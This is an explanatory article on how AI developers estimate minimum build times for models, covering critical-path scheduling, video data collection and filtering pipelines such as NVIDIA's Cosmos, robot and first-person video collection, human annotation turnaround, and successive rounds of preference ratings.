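# Iteration speed and data acquisition as limits on how fast AI models are trained and released

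## How a minimum build time is estimated

The minimum build time of an AI model is the shortest time a developer would need to build and release it if nothing went wrong. Developers estimate it before starting, from factors such as how fast data can come in and how long a training run lasts. They use the estimate to see how early they could release the model and which improvements would let them release it sooner.

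Ethan He, an engineer who led work on video models at NVIDIA and later at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained how to estimate a minimum build time in a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*. xAI wanted its video generator, Grok Imagine, in three months, which he says did not look possible to him at first. When the interviewers asked whether the team had simply taken a deadline and worked backwards, he said the date came from first principles. This meant asking how fast the team could acquire videos and how long one iteration would take, where an iteration is changing something, training a model and testing it. It also meant asking how much sooner the work would finish with more GPUs, the chips that do the training, and how long any data made by people would take to arrive. He said the answers together lead to the question that matters: "What's the minimum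 number of days that is possible to achieve something?"

He gave no number for any of the four and declined to describe xAI's own process in detail, so outsiders cannot check his team's answer. He also did not explain how to combine the answers, and adding them up usually gives the wrong number.

NVIDIA, his former employer, uses a version of the same exercise, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. For about thirty years he has made his staff compare everything they do with the "speed of light", his shorthand for the limit that physics sets. He applies it to cost and headcount as well as time. In his example, a job takes 74 days. Huang wants to know how long it would take if everyone started again from nothing, rather than hear an offer to do it in 72. The answer might be six days, and he then wants to hear the reasons for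 the other 68. Some of those reasons may be good, such as a saving in cost, but at least people then know what they are.

Ethan He's limits are less rigid than Huang's. How quickly a labelling firm can deliver ten thousand video descriptions depends on the contract, the wage and the number of workers, not on a law of physics. A minimum build time therefore applies only to a model of a particular size and quality, built with particular chips and suppliers, and accepting a worse model can shorten it.

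### What has to happen, and in what units

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model for its intended use, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to the rest of a product, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and release it.

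Pre-training takes enormous amounts of computing, while data preparation and post-training can take a lot of human labour. No single purchase speeds up all of these stages, so a developer has to decide which ones to spend money on.

A video model requires a longer chain of steps. Ethan He, drawing on his work on NVIDIA's Cosmos model, described the usual order to Latent Space. People write detailed descriptions of some videos, and a captioning model trained on such descriptions writes the rest. Engineers then train a compressor that shrinks pictures and video to a manageable size, train an image model, and build the video model on top of it. Some of this order is unavoidable, since a captioning model cannot learn to describe videos until people have written descriptions for it to learn from. The image model comes first mainly to save money, because a billion captioned images teach the link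 between words and pictures at far lower cost than a billion captioned videos would. A team in a hurry can therefore reconsider whether to train the image model first.

A few units recur throughout the subject:

- A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time.
- A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one of those calculations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Developers count the computing that a training run needs in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.
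- A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the model's artificial neurons, and training consists of adjusting them. Ethan He mentions an open video model, LTX, with 19 billion.
- A token is the piece in which a model takes in data: a word or part of a word or, for video, a small patch of the compressed picture. Five seconds of video came to 50,000 or 60,000 tokens in Cosmos, by his recollection, and the whole training set to tens of trillions.
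- A batch is the group of examples that the model processes before the training program adjusts the parameters once.

Training updates a model's parameters one batch at a time, and each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Extra chips can shorten each update but cannot run successive updates at the same time, which is one reason a training schedule has a minimum length.

### How long one step takes

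Nearly every step in such a project fits the same formula:

time = fixed delay + volume ÷ rate

The fixed delay is the time before anything useful arrives, and it is about the same for small and large orders. The remaining time depends on how much the team needs and how much arrives per day.

As an invented example, suppose a team wants 100,000 video descriptions. It takes 5 days to write the instructions and train the writers, who then produce 10,000 descriptions a day, so the whole job takes 5 + 10 = 15 days. With twice as many writers it takes 10 days, and with ten times as many it takes 6. Adding more writers can't bring it below 5 days, and a very large group would take longer to recruit and train.

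Spending more money mostly increases the rate of work. It can sometimes shorten the fixed delay too, for instance by paying a supplier who already has trained people waiting, but that is often harder. The fixed delay limits the total speedup, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. As Huang explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast, if computation makes up half of a job and you make it a million times faster, the whole job becomes only about twice as fast. In the order for descriptions, a third of the original 15 days is fixed delay, so no amount of extra labour can make the order arrive more than three times as fast.

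Ethan He's questions fit this formula, though not one to one. The time needed to acquire videos depends mostly on volume and rate, with some delay at the start for agreements and for the software that fetches the videos. The turnaround time for human data is the whole right-hand side, delay and delivery together. The question about GPUs concerns how a higher rate affects the training steps, rather than a separate step.

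The total time spent on iterations is hard to estimate because it is the length of one iteration multiplied by the number of iterations, and nobody knows at the outset how many it will take to get a good model. An estimator can use the smallest number that seems credible, but that choice is a judgement, and it may affect the estimate more than any of the quantities that can be measured.

### Why the longest chain sets the date

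Once each step has a duration, all that remains is to record which steps must wait for others. James Kelley of Remington Rand and Morgan Walker of DuPont developed this scheduling method in the late 1950s, and auditors now use it to judge large public programmes. *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the longest-duration path through the sequence of activities. That path determines the earliest date the project can finish.

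A tiny case shows how it works. A team needs 20 days to collect its videos and 15 days to write and test its training code. Different people do these jobs, so both start on day 0. The training run needs the videos and the code, and takes 25 days. Added together, the three jobs come to 60 days of work. But the run can start as soon as the slower of the two preparations is done, on day 20, and it ends on day 45:

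minimum build time = max(20, 15) + 25 = 45 days

Now let the team spend money to do one of the jobs in half the time.

| What the team speeds up | Finishing day | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 0 |
| Training code, from 15 days to 7.5 | 45 | 0 |
| Video collection, from 20 days to 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Training run, from 25 days to 12.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 |

Halving the work on the code does not bring the finishing date forward, because the team would still have to wait for the videos. The code could already be up to 5 days late without delaying the finish, a margin that GAO calls float or slack. Halving the video collection removes 10 days of work but brings the date forward by only 5, because from day 10 the team would be waiting for the code. The training run is the only task where every day cut brings the finishing date forward by a day.

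A binding limit is a step or resource whose improvement would bring the finishing date forward. In the original plan, video collection and the training run are both binding limits. Once collection is cut to 10 days, the code replaces it as a binding limit. Because binding limits can change quickly, a team that keeps buying more of what was scarce last month may be wasting its money.

The estimate depends on assumptions about which jobs have to wait for others, as well as on how long each job takes. Small changes to those assumptions can matter as much as changes to the durations. If the same three engineers have to collect the videos and write the code, the two jobs can no longer run side by side, and the minimum goes from 45 days back up to 60 even though no job takes longer. The same happens when two jobs compete for one GPU cluster.

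The minimum build time can be shorter if stages overlap, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes they often do in practice. Suppose videos arrive at a steady pace and the training run can begin with the first half of them. That half has arrived by day 10 and the code is ready on day 15, so the run can start on day 15 and finish on day 40. The remaining videos arrive by day 20, well before the run reaches them. The run finishes 5 days earlier than if it had waited for all the videos.

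### A lower bound is not a forecast

The 45-day estimate assumes that everything goes right the first time. No run crashes, nobody discovers on day 38 that a tenth of the videos had the wrong captions, the first results don't lead anyone to redesign the model, and engineers never wait for a colleague to reply. Real projects have all of these problems, and each can only add time. If the steps and their shortest durations are right, the build will therefore take at least 45 days.

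The most worrying omission from a minimum build time is time for bugs, because even careful teams have them. Ethan He told Latent Space that many of the improvements in a model come from finding small bugs in the data and training pipelines, and that these give the biggest boost to quality. If he is right, looking for bugs is a large part of the work, and probably no one has ever run a project without spending days on it. He also argues that quick iterations leave more room for errors and more chances to spot them.

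His explanation of why the work at xAI went fast also includes factors outside his four questions. He credits a small, close team that had about one meeting a day, strong existing infrastructure, and what he had learned from building Cosmos. The estimate accounts for the infrastructure through the length of an iteration. It leaves out the small number of meetings and his experience, which are only reasons to expect that this team would finish closer to its minimum build time than another team would.

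Projects also overshoot for a purely statistical reason. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two parallel paths that meet at a milestone, each with a 60 percent chance of being on time. The milestone needs both, so its chance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. With a third such path it is 22 percent. These figures assume that the delays are unrelated. If a common cause tended to delay all the paths together, the joint odds would be somewhat better. Finishing one path early does not make up for finishing another late, because the milestone requires every path to be complete. Slack reduces the effect, but when a training run needs videos, captions, a compressor, working code and a free cluster, a delay in any of them can hold it up. The extreme case in GAO's guide is a Coast Guard ship whose February 2011 schedule had 57 predecessors converging on one delivery milestone,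 which was already five days behind.

A planner who has to promise a date needs a forecast rather than the minimum build time. The usual method starts from the same network of steps but gives each step a range of durations instead of a single one, then simulates the whole schedule many times to see how often it finishes by a given day. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* gives the example of an organisation that adopts the date it has a 70 percent chance of meeting.

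Other forecasts ignore the steps and extrapolate from past projects. Cosmos took about a year, so a forecaster with only that precedent would have predicted perhaps a year for the next video model, or ten months with some credit for experience. A strength of this approach is that the estimate already includes the crashes, redesigns and meetings of the earlier project. But it doesn't show which step to speed up, and it carries over whatever was slow for no good reason, which is Huang's complaint about going from 74 days to 72. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead forecasts what AI in general might be able to do by 2030, with scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

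A lower bound is also much easier to disprove than a forecast, because one fast project is enough. If a team finishes a project in 40 days when the estimated minimum was 45, whoever made the estimate either overestimated a duration or wrongly assumed that one step had to wait for another.

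## Collecting and preparing video

Ethan He's first question was how fast a team can acquire videos. The team has to download them and get permission to use them. Software then cuts them into clips, discards most of the clips, describes the rest in words and converts them to a form the model can read. Each step has its own rate, and a team can speed up most of them by adding machines. Footage that nobody has filmed yet, such as a robot folding laundry, is much slower to get because the team can collect it only as fast as people record it.

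### Permission and access

NVIDIA trained Cosmos on proprietary video collections and public internet video. Public video takes little time to get once the developer has written software to fetch it, unless the website limits how fast each visitor can download. A licensed collection arrives only after both sides agree on a price and on how the developer may use the footage. The delay from licensing is therefore almost all fixed, and extra GPUs don't shorten it.

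A team can spread that delay over more footage by signing with an owner who has a large collection. In September 2024 the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, a video-model company, train a model on its library. But film libraries are small by the standards of this field. Twenty thousand two-hour films total 40,000 hours, or 1/500 of the raw video collected for the first Cosmos model.

Taking public video without asking avoids the wait but can lead to a lawsuit. In August 2024 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked internal messages, that NVIDIA staff were collecting YouTube videos for Cosmos. David Millette, who publishes videos on YouTube, sued the company the same month. Court cases take far longer than a three-month build, so such a suit may not delay the first model. But a later ruling or settlement could bar the team from using some of the videos, and it would then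 have to prepare its data again and perhaps retrain.

### Download and storage

He gave Latent Space a rough calculation of the volume. A billion videos at 5 megabytes each take up 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. The time to move them depends on the network connection:

5 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 = 4 × 10¹⁶ bits

4 × 10¹⁶ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days

That is for a connection that sustains 100 gigabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer takes 46 days.

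Those figures are for a finished collection, and a team usually has to download far more video than it keeps. If the raw video runs at 5 megabits per second, a plausible rate for 720p, the lowest resolution NVIDIA accepted for Cosmos, an hour takes up 2.25 gigabytes. The 20 million hours NVIDIA gathered would then come to 45 petabytes. Downloading that would take 42 days at 100 gigabits per second and well over a year at 10. A team in a hurry would therefore try to reject videos before downloading them, for instance by length or title.

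The main constraint on storing video is money. One of the interview's hosts looked up Amazon's prices and found that storing 5 petabytes costs about $100,000 a month. Moving them out of Amazon's cloud once costs about $230,000, though moving data in is free. He said each training run probably has to pull the whole collection once, and that teams often also store a compressed version of every video, which roughly doubles the space needed. He put the total for storage and network at a few million dollars a month, not counting GPUs. At Amazon's prices, 10 petabytes cost $200,000 a month to store and $460,000 to move out once, so a monthly bill of $2 million implies moving everything out about four times a month.

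Keeping the videos next to the GPUs would avoid most of the transfer charges. He warned, though, that people who build GPU data centres might not have planned for that much storage. If they haven't, the team has to wait for more disks.

### From raw video to clips

NVIDIA has described three generations of its pipeline in unusual detail. The first is in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The second, for the model Cosmos-Predict2.5, is in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), and the third is in *Cosmos 3* (2026).

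| Model | Raw video | Clips for pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, January 2025 | 20 million hours | about 100 million |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, November 2025 | 35 million hours | about 200 million |
| Cosmos 3, June 2026 | 3 billion videos | 348 million |

The pipeline first detects shot changes, because clips that contain cuts would teach the model that one scene can suddenly turn into another. NVIDIA compared four programs for finding cuts. On the hardest of its test collections, TransNetV2, a small neural network, scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cuts and false alarms, while an older method that detects sudden colour changes scored 0.48. NVIDIA chose TransNetV2 partly for its accuracy and partly because it runs well on GPUs. The first pipeline dropped clips shorter than 2 seconds and split those longer than a minute.

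The next step is transcoding, which means re-encoding every clip in the same video format. The H100, then NVIDIA's main chip for training, has circuits for decoding video but none for encoding it. The L40S, a less powerful chip, has both and was about 17 percent faster in NVIDIA's test, even though the engineers paired the H100 with 28 processor cores and the L40S with only one. Software made a much bigger difference. By processing clips in groups and replacing the standard conversion program for most of the work, NVIDIA transcoded video about 5.5 times as fast on the same L40S. Without those changes, a team would have had to buy several times as many chips to reach the same speed.

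### Filtering

Developers discard most video clips before training. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA cut its raw video into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 4 percent, compared with 30 percent in the first Cosmos pipeline. The filters remove clips with poor picture quality, too little or too much motion, overlaid text, or clumsy transitions.

A stricter filter means the team has to acquire more video. Getting 100 million good clips takes about 330 million candidates if 30 percent pass, and 2.5 billion if 4 percent pass. Stricter filtering may give a better model, and NVIDIA credits cleaner data with part of the improvement, but it also lengthens the minimum build time unless the earlier steps have spare capacity. Other developers discard even more by some measures. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026), which describes a model for multi-shot video with sound, reports a final dataset that takes up about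 0.6 percent of the original storage, although a share of storage is not directly comparable with a share of clips.

Because so much video is discarded, the order of the filters affects how much computation they need. NVIDIA starts with the tests that need the least computation and ends with the one that needs the most, a check by a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text and can answer questions about what a picture shows. If the check ran at the fastest rate NVIDIA measured for such a model writing captions, about 2 clips per second on one H100 GPU, 1,000 of these GPUs would need 35 days to go through 6 billion clips and a little over a day to go through 200 million.

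Finding duplicates is harder because it requires comparing clips with one another, and 100 million clips form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. NVIDIA therefore sorted the clips into 10,000 clusters of similar content and compared only clips in the same cluster. If each cluster held 10,000 clips, this would leave about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, a ten-thousandth of the original number. Removing duplicates cut the training data for the first Cosmos by about 30 percent.

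That pipeline captioned clips before removing duplicates, so NVIDIA captioned many clips that it later deleted. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA removed duplicates first.

### Captions and compressed features

A vision-language model then captions the surviving clips. The first Cosmos captioner processed eight frames from each clip and generated a caption of about 97 words. It initially captioned 0.21 clips per second on an H100. NVIDIA raised the rate to 1.96 by storing the model's numbers at lower precision, running 16 clips at a time and using faster software. At those rates, the changes cut the time to caption a billion clips on 1,000 GPUs from 55 days to 6. These estimates don't include the time needed to get the human-written examples the model learns from.

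Newer captioning methods take more work per clip. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA captioned every 5-second window separately and at several lengths, so a one-minute clip needs descriptions of twelve windows. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA replaced free-form text with a fixed set of fields, such as subjects, lighting and camera movement, because the earlier captions were accurate but left things out. Both changes should help the model, but they lengthen the captioning step unless the captioner also gets faster.

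The last conversion turns the pictures into the compressed features that the video model works with. Developers can do this once in advance and store the results, as He described, or repeat it each time the training program reads a clip. Storing the features saves GPU work when the team reads the same clip many times. But if the team changes the compressor, or even the way the program crops clips, it has to produce petabytes of features again. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA chose to encode during training, which removes a stage of preparation before the run but adds work to every training step.

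NVIDIA's team also reused the compressor from an existing open model, Wan2.2, without changing it, so they didn't have to train one before training the video model. For a team with a short deadline, skipping this step may help more than having a faster compressor.

Reading the data can still delay a run that has plenty of GPUs. Video takes up so much more space than text that the storage system may not deliver it fast enough, leaving the GPUs idle. He said the Cosmos team did a lot of work to prevent this.

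### How long the whole pipeline takes

NVIDIA sells software for these jobs, called NeMo Curator. According to NVIDIA, it can process 20 million hours of video in 40 days on Hopper chips, which include the H100, or in 14 days on the newer Blackwell chips. The test system had 128 of NVIDIA's DGX servers, or about 1,000 GPUs. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so they are probably close to the best case and can serve as a lower bound on processing time. NVIDIA also says ordinary processors drawing the same power would take more than three years, but in that comparison the ordinary processors ran unoptimised software.

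How videos move between stages affects the total processing time almost as much as the chips do. In a batch pipeline, all the videos finish one stage before any of them starts the next, so GPUs sit idle while CPUs decode video, and CPUs sit idle while GPUs work. A streaming pipeline sends each video to the next stage as soon as it is ready. NVIDIA measured 352 seconds of GPU time per hour of video for the batch pipeline and 195 for the streaming one. At those rates, processing 20 million hours of video on 1,000 GPUs would take 81 days in batches and 45 days with streaming.

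The slowest stage limits the throughput of a video pipeline, so the software has to keep shifting workers to it. NVIDIA's scheduler measures every stage and reassigns workers every three minutes. In NVIDIA's example, one GPU stage is 20 times faster than another, so with 32 GPUs the scheduler gives two to the fast stage and 30 to the slow one. With only eight GPUs, the fast stage still needs a whole GPU, which is idle most of the time. This is why NVIDIA found that throughput grew slightly faster than the number of GPUs.

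Spending more can greatly speed up the preparation of existing video, because clips can mostly be processed independently. NVIDIA says 2,000 H100s can process about a million hours of video a day, so 20 million hours would take about 20 days. Training can start on the first clips while the rest are being processed.

Teams also usually prepare their data more than once. A better captioner or a new filter requires another pass through the collection, so the time for one pass adds to the length of an iteration. NVIDIA rebuilt its data preparation system for Cosmos 3 with this in mind. The old system took 30 to 60 minutes to start a job, mainly because it had to combine records from many tables, while the new one takes about 5 minutes. Throughput rose tenfold, and large captioning jobs that used to take months now take weeks. The new system also splits the work into small pieces that can run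 on any free GPUs. This makes good use of a shared cluster, but data preparation may have to wait when a training run occupies most of the GPUs.

### Video that somebody has to film

The internet has plenty of cooking videos but almost no recordings of robots cooking. Robot developers need data on how the arm or hand moved as well as what the scene looked like, and ordinary video doesn't include the movement data. They collect it in two main ways. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records every movement. In first-person (egocentric) recording, people wear a camera on their head while they do ordinary work, and software often estimates their hand positions afterwards.

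For filmed video the rate depends on people. Suppose a company has 1,000 recorders who each film for 4 hours a day, and half the footage is usable:

1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 2,000 usable hours a day

100,000 hours ÷ 2,000 = 50 days

If the recorders work five days a week, the 50 days of recording take 70 calendar days. Hiring them, sending out cameras and checking the first recordings add a fixed delay.

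The figure of one half for usable video is an assumption, and the real share varies a lot between collections. *Ego Guidance* (2026), a method for training robots partly on human video, kept 66 percent of DROID, a public set of robot recordings, after removing failures and episodes with no motion or no valid labels. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes work that kept only stable clips with a visible hand from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. That left 975 of 3,976 hours, or about 25 percent.

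| Share usable | Usable hours a day | Days to reach 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2,640 | 38 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 50 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 100 |

Keeping more of the footage would shorten the wait, but it can hurt performance. Adding unfiltered Ego4D video made the robot worse, while adding only the quarter that passed the filter made it better. Footage that fails one test may still suit another purpose. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), researchers had about 12,000 hours with reliable hand movements and about 120,000 more that they could use only as plain video.

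Real robot projects have collected data much more slowly than the invented company would. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, or about 27 hours a day, according to the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* The 1,000 recorders would pass that total in five days. But robot data doesn't necessarily have to be collected this slowly. If one robot station yields 2 usable hours on each of 250 working days, 20 stations are enough to collect 10,000 hours in a year, and more stations would take less time.

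The cost and difficulty of adding stations limit teleoperation. Each station needs a robot, control equipment, a prepared scene and a trained operator for as long as it records. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that even ALOHA, a low-cost design, costs about $20,000 per station. A thousand stations would cost about $20 million before wages, and someone would have to build them first. A thousand head cameras cost far less, and a developer can buy them ready-made.

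*HumanScale* puts all public robot data at about 20,000 hours and says that a single release of first-person video, Egocentric-100K, is several times larger. *HubEgo-100K* had 10,124 hours in its first release and is meant to reach 100,000. *EgoVerse* (2026) pooled 1,362 hours of first-person recordings from academic labs and companies. NVIDIA used 41,300 hours of first-person recordings for Cosmos 3 but only about 5,400 hours of robot data, all of it from public collections. Collection rates can't be calculated from these totals without the dates when filming began and ended.

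Hours of video are an imperfect measure of a dataset's value because the variety of tasks also matters. *HubEgo-100K* cites an experiment in which removing a quarter of the tasks from a robot's training data reduced its performance as much as removing 49 percent of the data. A thousand people filming themselves washing dishes would reach 100,000 hours on schedule, but the footage would be of little use. Finding varied workplaces takes organisation, which probably lengthens the fixed delay more than it lowers the daily rate.

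An hour of human video can also train a robot better than an hour of teleoperation, at least on simple jobs. *HumanEgo* (2026) trained a robot to serve bread. After 8 minutes of human recordings, the robot succeeded 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a standard method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. When the same method was used for both kinds of data, the success rate was 95 percent with 30 minutes of human video and 65 percent with 30 minutes of teleoperation. These results cover one task, and human video may help less on others. In the *EgoVerse* experiments, which several labs repeated on different robots, more human data generally helped, but how much depended on how closely the data matched what the robot had to learn.

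### What synthetic video can replace

If filming is slow, a team can make some of its footage with a computer. A simulator draws scenes from explicit rules about objects and motion, and a video model generates them from what it learned in training. Both methods shift the limit from people's time to computing power, which is much easier to buy in bulk.

NVIDIA uses synthetic video mainly to fill gaps. The 3 billion source videos for Cosmos 3 included too few examples of robots, unusual traffic and warehouse forklift accidents, so NVIDIA simulated them. A simulator can produce accidents without anyone having to stage them, and it can record the exact position of every object. The quantities NVIDIA reports are modest. To specialise Cosmos 3 in animating still images, it used about 20,000 synthetic clips, roughly 6 percent of the training tokens, together with filtered real footage and 1,000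 hand-picked videos.

Robots trained on generated video have also learned movements that nobody demonstrated. Li's *Robotics has a scaling law* describes DreamGen, a project that began with teleoperated recordings of a humanoid picking up an object and putting it down. A video model then generated videos of the robot doing other things in other places, and after training on them the robot could perform 22 new behaviours. Each doubling of the number of generated videos raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much computing as the one before.

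A video generator can't supply knowledge it doesn't have. Li identifies contact, soft materials and long sequences as weak spots. For example, a generated hand may close convincingly around a mug that would slip out of a real one. A robot that learns to grip from such videos will learn the wrong grip, however many it is trained on. NVIDIA evidently has a similar concern, since it removes cartoons and video games from its internet footage to keep unrealistic physics out of the model.

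Ordinary human video has a related gap. LAPA, another system Li describes, learned from video without robot commands. It followed instructions and handled unfamiliar objects better than a model trained on real robot actions, but it failed more often at grasping.

Cheap video may therefore be most useful for reducing how much robot data a team needs. After learning from more than a million hours of internet video, the model V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings. According to Li, it then succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time at picking up and putting down objects it had never seen. Ten robots that each yield 2 usable hours a day would record 62 hours in just over three days.

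How far this can go is the main uncertainty in any estimate for a general-purpose robot model. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that one robot would need about 70,000 years to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the number used to train the 2023 language model Llama 2. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. The post then assumes that simulation can replace nine-tenths of that robot time and human video nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves 0.7 years. If simulation and human video teach the same things, only one of those reductions applies and the answer is 7 years. The post acknowledges this risk, and also that learning to handle objects may require real robot data.

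## Waiting for data made by people

Ethan He's last question was about the turnaround time for data made by people, which includes descriptions of videos, ratings of a model's answers, worked solutions, and tasks with the tests that grade them. Hiring more workers speeds up production but not the set-up before it, and gives reviewers more to check at once.

### From the order to the delivery

An order starts with a specification, the written instructions and examples that define good work. The developer, or a company it hires, then recruits workers, gives them practice items and keeps those who do well. These workers produce items, reviewers check them, and the workers redo the rejected ones.

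Even a small annotation job takes weeks. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a study of automatic meeting summaries, describes a planned four-week schedule, with one week for annotators to learn the definitions and three for the work itself. Each item took 25 minutes on average. The researchers met the annotators twice in the first week of work and weekly after that, and planned to send poor work back.

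Harder judgements take more training. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) describes how the Global Terrorism Database trains people to identify attacks in documents. All the annotators on that project hold at least a master's degree, and new ones still need 25 to 40 hours of practice with feedback. This usually takes a few weeks because they have other duties. A developer that paid people to train full time could fit the same hours into one week.

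Some projects let workers start only after they pass a test, so set-up time can't be predicted exactly. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), each worker first did ten practice tasks. About 9 percent of these were attention tests, which catch people who aren't reading carefully. A group could start real work only after passing at least 85 percent of these tests. The researchers also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the developers hired outside annotators through a competitive tender and kept only those whose practice answers agreed closely enough with an expert's.

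Suppose a team orders 10,000 expert-written tasks. Each takes 3 hours to write, 300 experts work 20 hours a week, reviewers accept 70 percent, and set-up takes two weeks. If the experts replace every rejected task with a new one:

10,000 ÷ 0.7 = 14,286 tasks to write

14,286 × 3 = 42,857 hours

42,857 ÷ (300 × 20) = 7.1 weeks

2 + 7.1 = 9.1 weeks

| Change to the order | Weeks until the last task arrives |
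|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| 600 experts | 5.6 |
| 3,000 experts | 2.7 |
| Set-up in one week | 8.1 |
| Reviewers accept 90% | 7.6 |
| Experts repair a rejected task in 1 hour | 7.5 |

Doubling the number of experts saves three and a half weeks, much less than half the total time. Clearer instructions that raise the acceptance rate to 90 percent save about as much time as hiring 86 more experts. The row with 3,000 experts is optimistic, since set-up would probably take longer than two weeks.

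The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep up. The 300 experts write 2,000 tasks a week, so if each review takes half an hour, the team needs 25 full-time reviewers to cover 1,000 hours of review a week. With only 10 reviewers, the order would take almost 20 weeks, even with twice as many experts.

In the original plan, about 1,400 accepted tasks arrive each week from the third week on, so the team can start training before the last task arrives. More importantly, it can find out early whether its instructions were wrong. If it discovers such a mistake only after the full delivery, it has to repeat seven weeks of production.

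### Descriptions of videos

He told Latent Space that the Cosmos labellers had to describe a video in enough detail for a blind person who heard the text to reconstruct the video in their head. The descriptions had to include every object, character and interaction, as well as the dialogue.

Descriptions like that are long. In *CLIP-CC-Bench* (2026), a test set of 200 film clips, people wrote an average of 402 words for a 90-second clip, and the longest description had 1,011. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that crowdworkers without special training wrote about 100 words per video, compared with about 400 from people who followed a structured specification and had their work checked. The crowdworkers also made severe errors, because most lacked the vocabulary for camera movements and other effects. A team that skips the set-up to save two weeks may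 therefore receive descriptions it can't use.

People can produce written descriptions faster by speaking than by typing. Four graduate students described the *CLIP-CC-Bench* clips aloud. Software transcribed the recordings, a person checked the text against the audio, and a language model corrected the grammar. Saying 402 words at 150 words a minute takes less than 3 minutes, while typing them at 40 words a minute takes about 10. Watching the clips and checking the text add time to both methods. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) describes a similar tool for images and 3D scenes. It requires at least 60 seconds of speech for each image or scene, and a language model then merges several people's descriptions.

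People can also correct a machine's caption instead of writing one from scratch. For *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), 21 annotators followed written rules to edit captions from six models, fixing material errors and keeping whatever was accurate. The study did this to compare the models, but a developer could collect training examples the same way. However, an editor may not notice what the machine left out, and omissions matter a lot under He's rule.

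Careful checking can still take up the time saved. In *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026), annotators took about a month to describe the videos for a test set, with at least one other person reviewing every sample. A developer with little time would try to have people write only a few descriptions and leave the rest to a captioning model.

### Why ratings come in rounds

A rating takes much less time than a description. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Their choices train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this process as a single pass. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),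 however, developers of real products rarely stop after one pass.

Developers need to collect human ratings in several passes because the ratings describe the answers of a particular model. After training, the model gives different answers, and the reward model has not been trained to score those. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta therefore collected ratings in weekly batches, over 1.4 million comparisons in all, and gathered new ratings of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. It trained five successive versions with human feedback.

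*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, in which Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the ratings collected by then, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model directly on the rated pairs.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well old ratings predict new ones. The team at Meta built a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and retrained its reward model whenever a new batch of ratings came in. The table gives the share of pairs for which the reward model picked the answer people preferred. Guessing would score 50 percent.

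| Latest ratings used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy falls sharply on the next batch but doesn't keep falling after that. Adding new ratings restores it without reducing accuracy on old batches, so the old ratings are still worth keeping. These figures are for conversations that raters read afterwards. When raters chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was only 50 to 55 percent. Changes in the model can't explain the whole drop, because the product and the questions raters were asked also changed during the project.

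The team also compared two models that started from the same version, one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a test with users, the model trained on the newer prompts scored 10.6 percent higher on engagement.

Because each round needs the model from the round before, the rounds run in series. Suppose a team wants six rounds, each with 5 days of rating and 3 days of training and testing:

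6 × (5 + 3) = 48 days

Twice as many raters would cut this to 33 days, and instant ratings would cut it to 18 days. The team could instead place all six orders at once with six times as many raters and finish in 8 days, but every rating would be of the first model's answers.

At Meta, the batches in the table were 25, 31 and 41 days apart. The team made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Each release also went through a seven-day test on users, which more raters could not have shortened.

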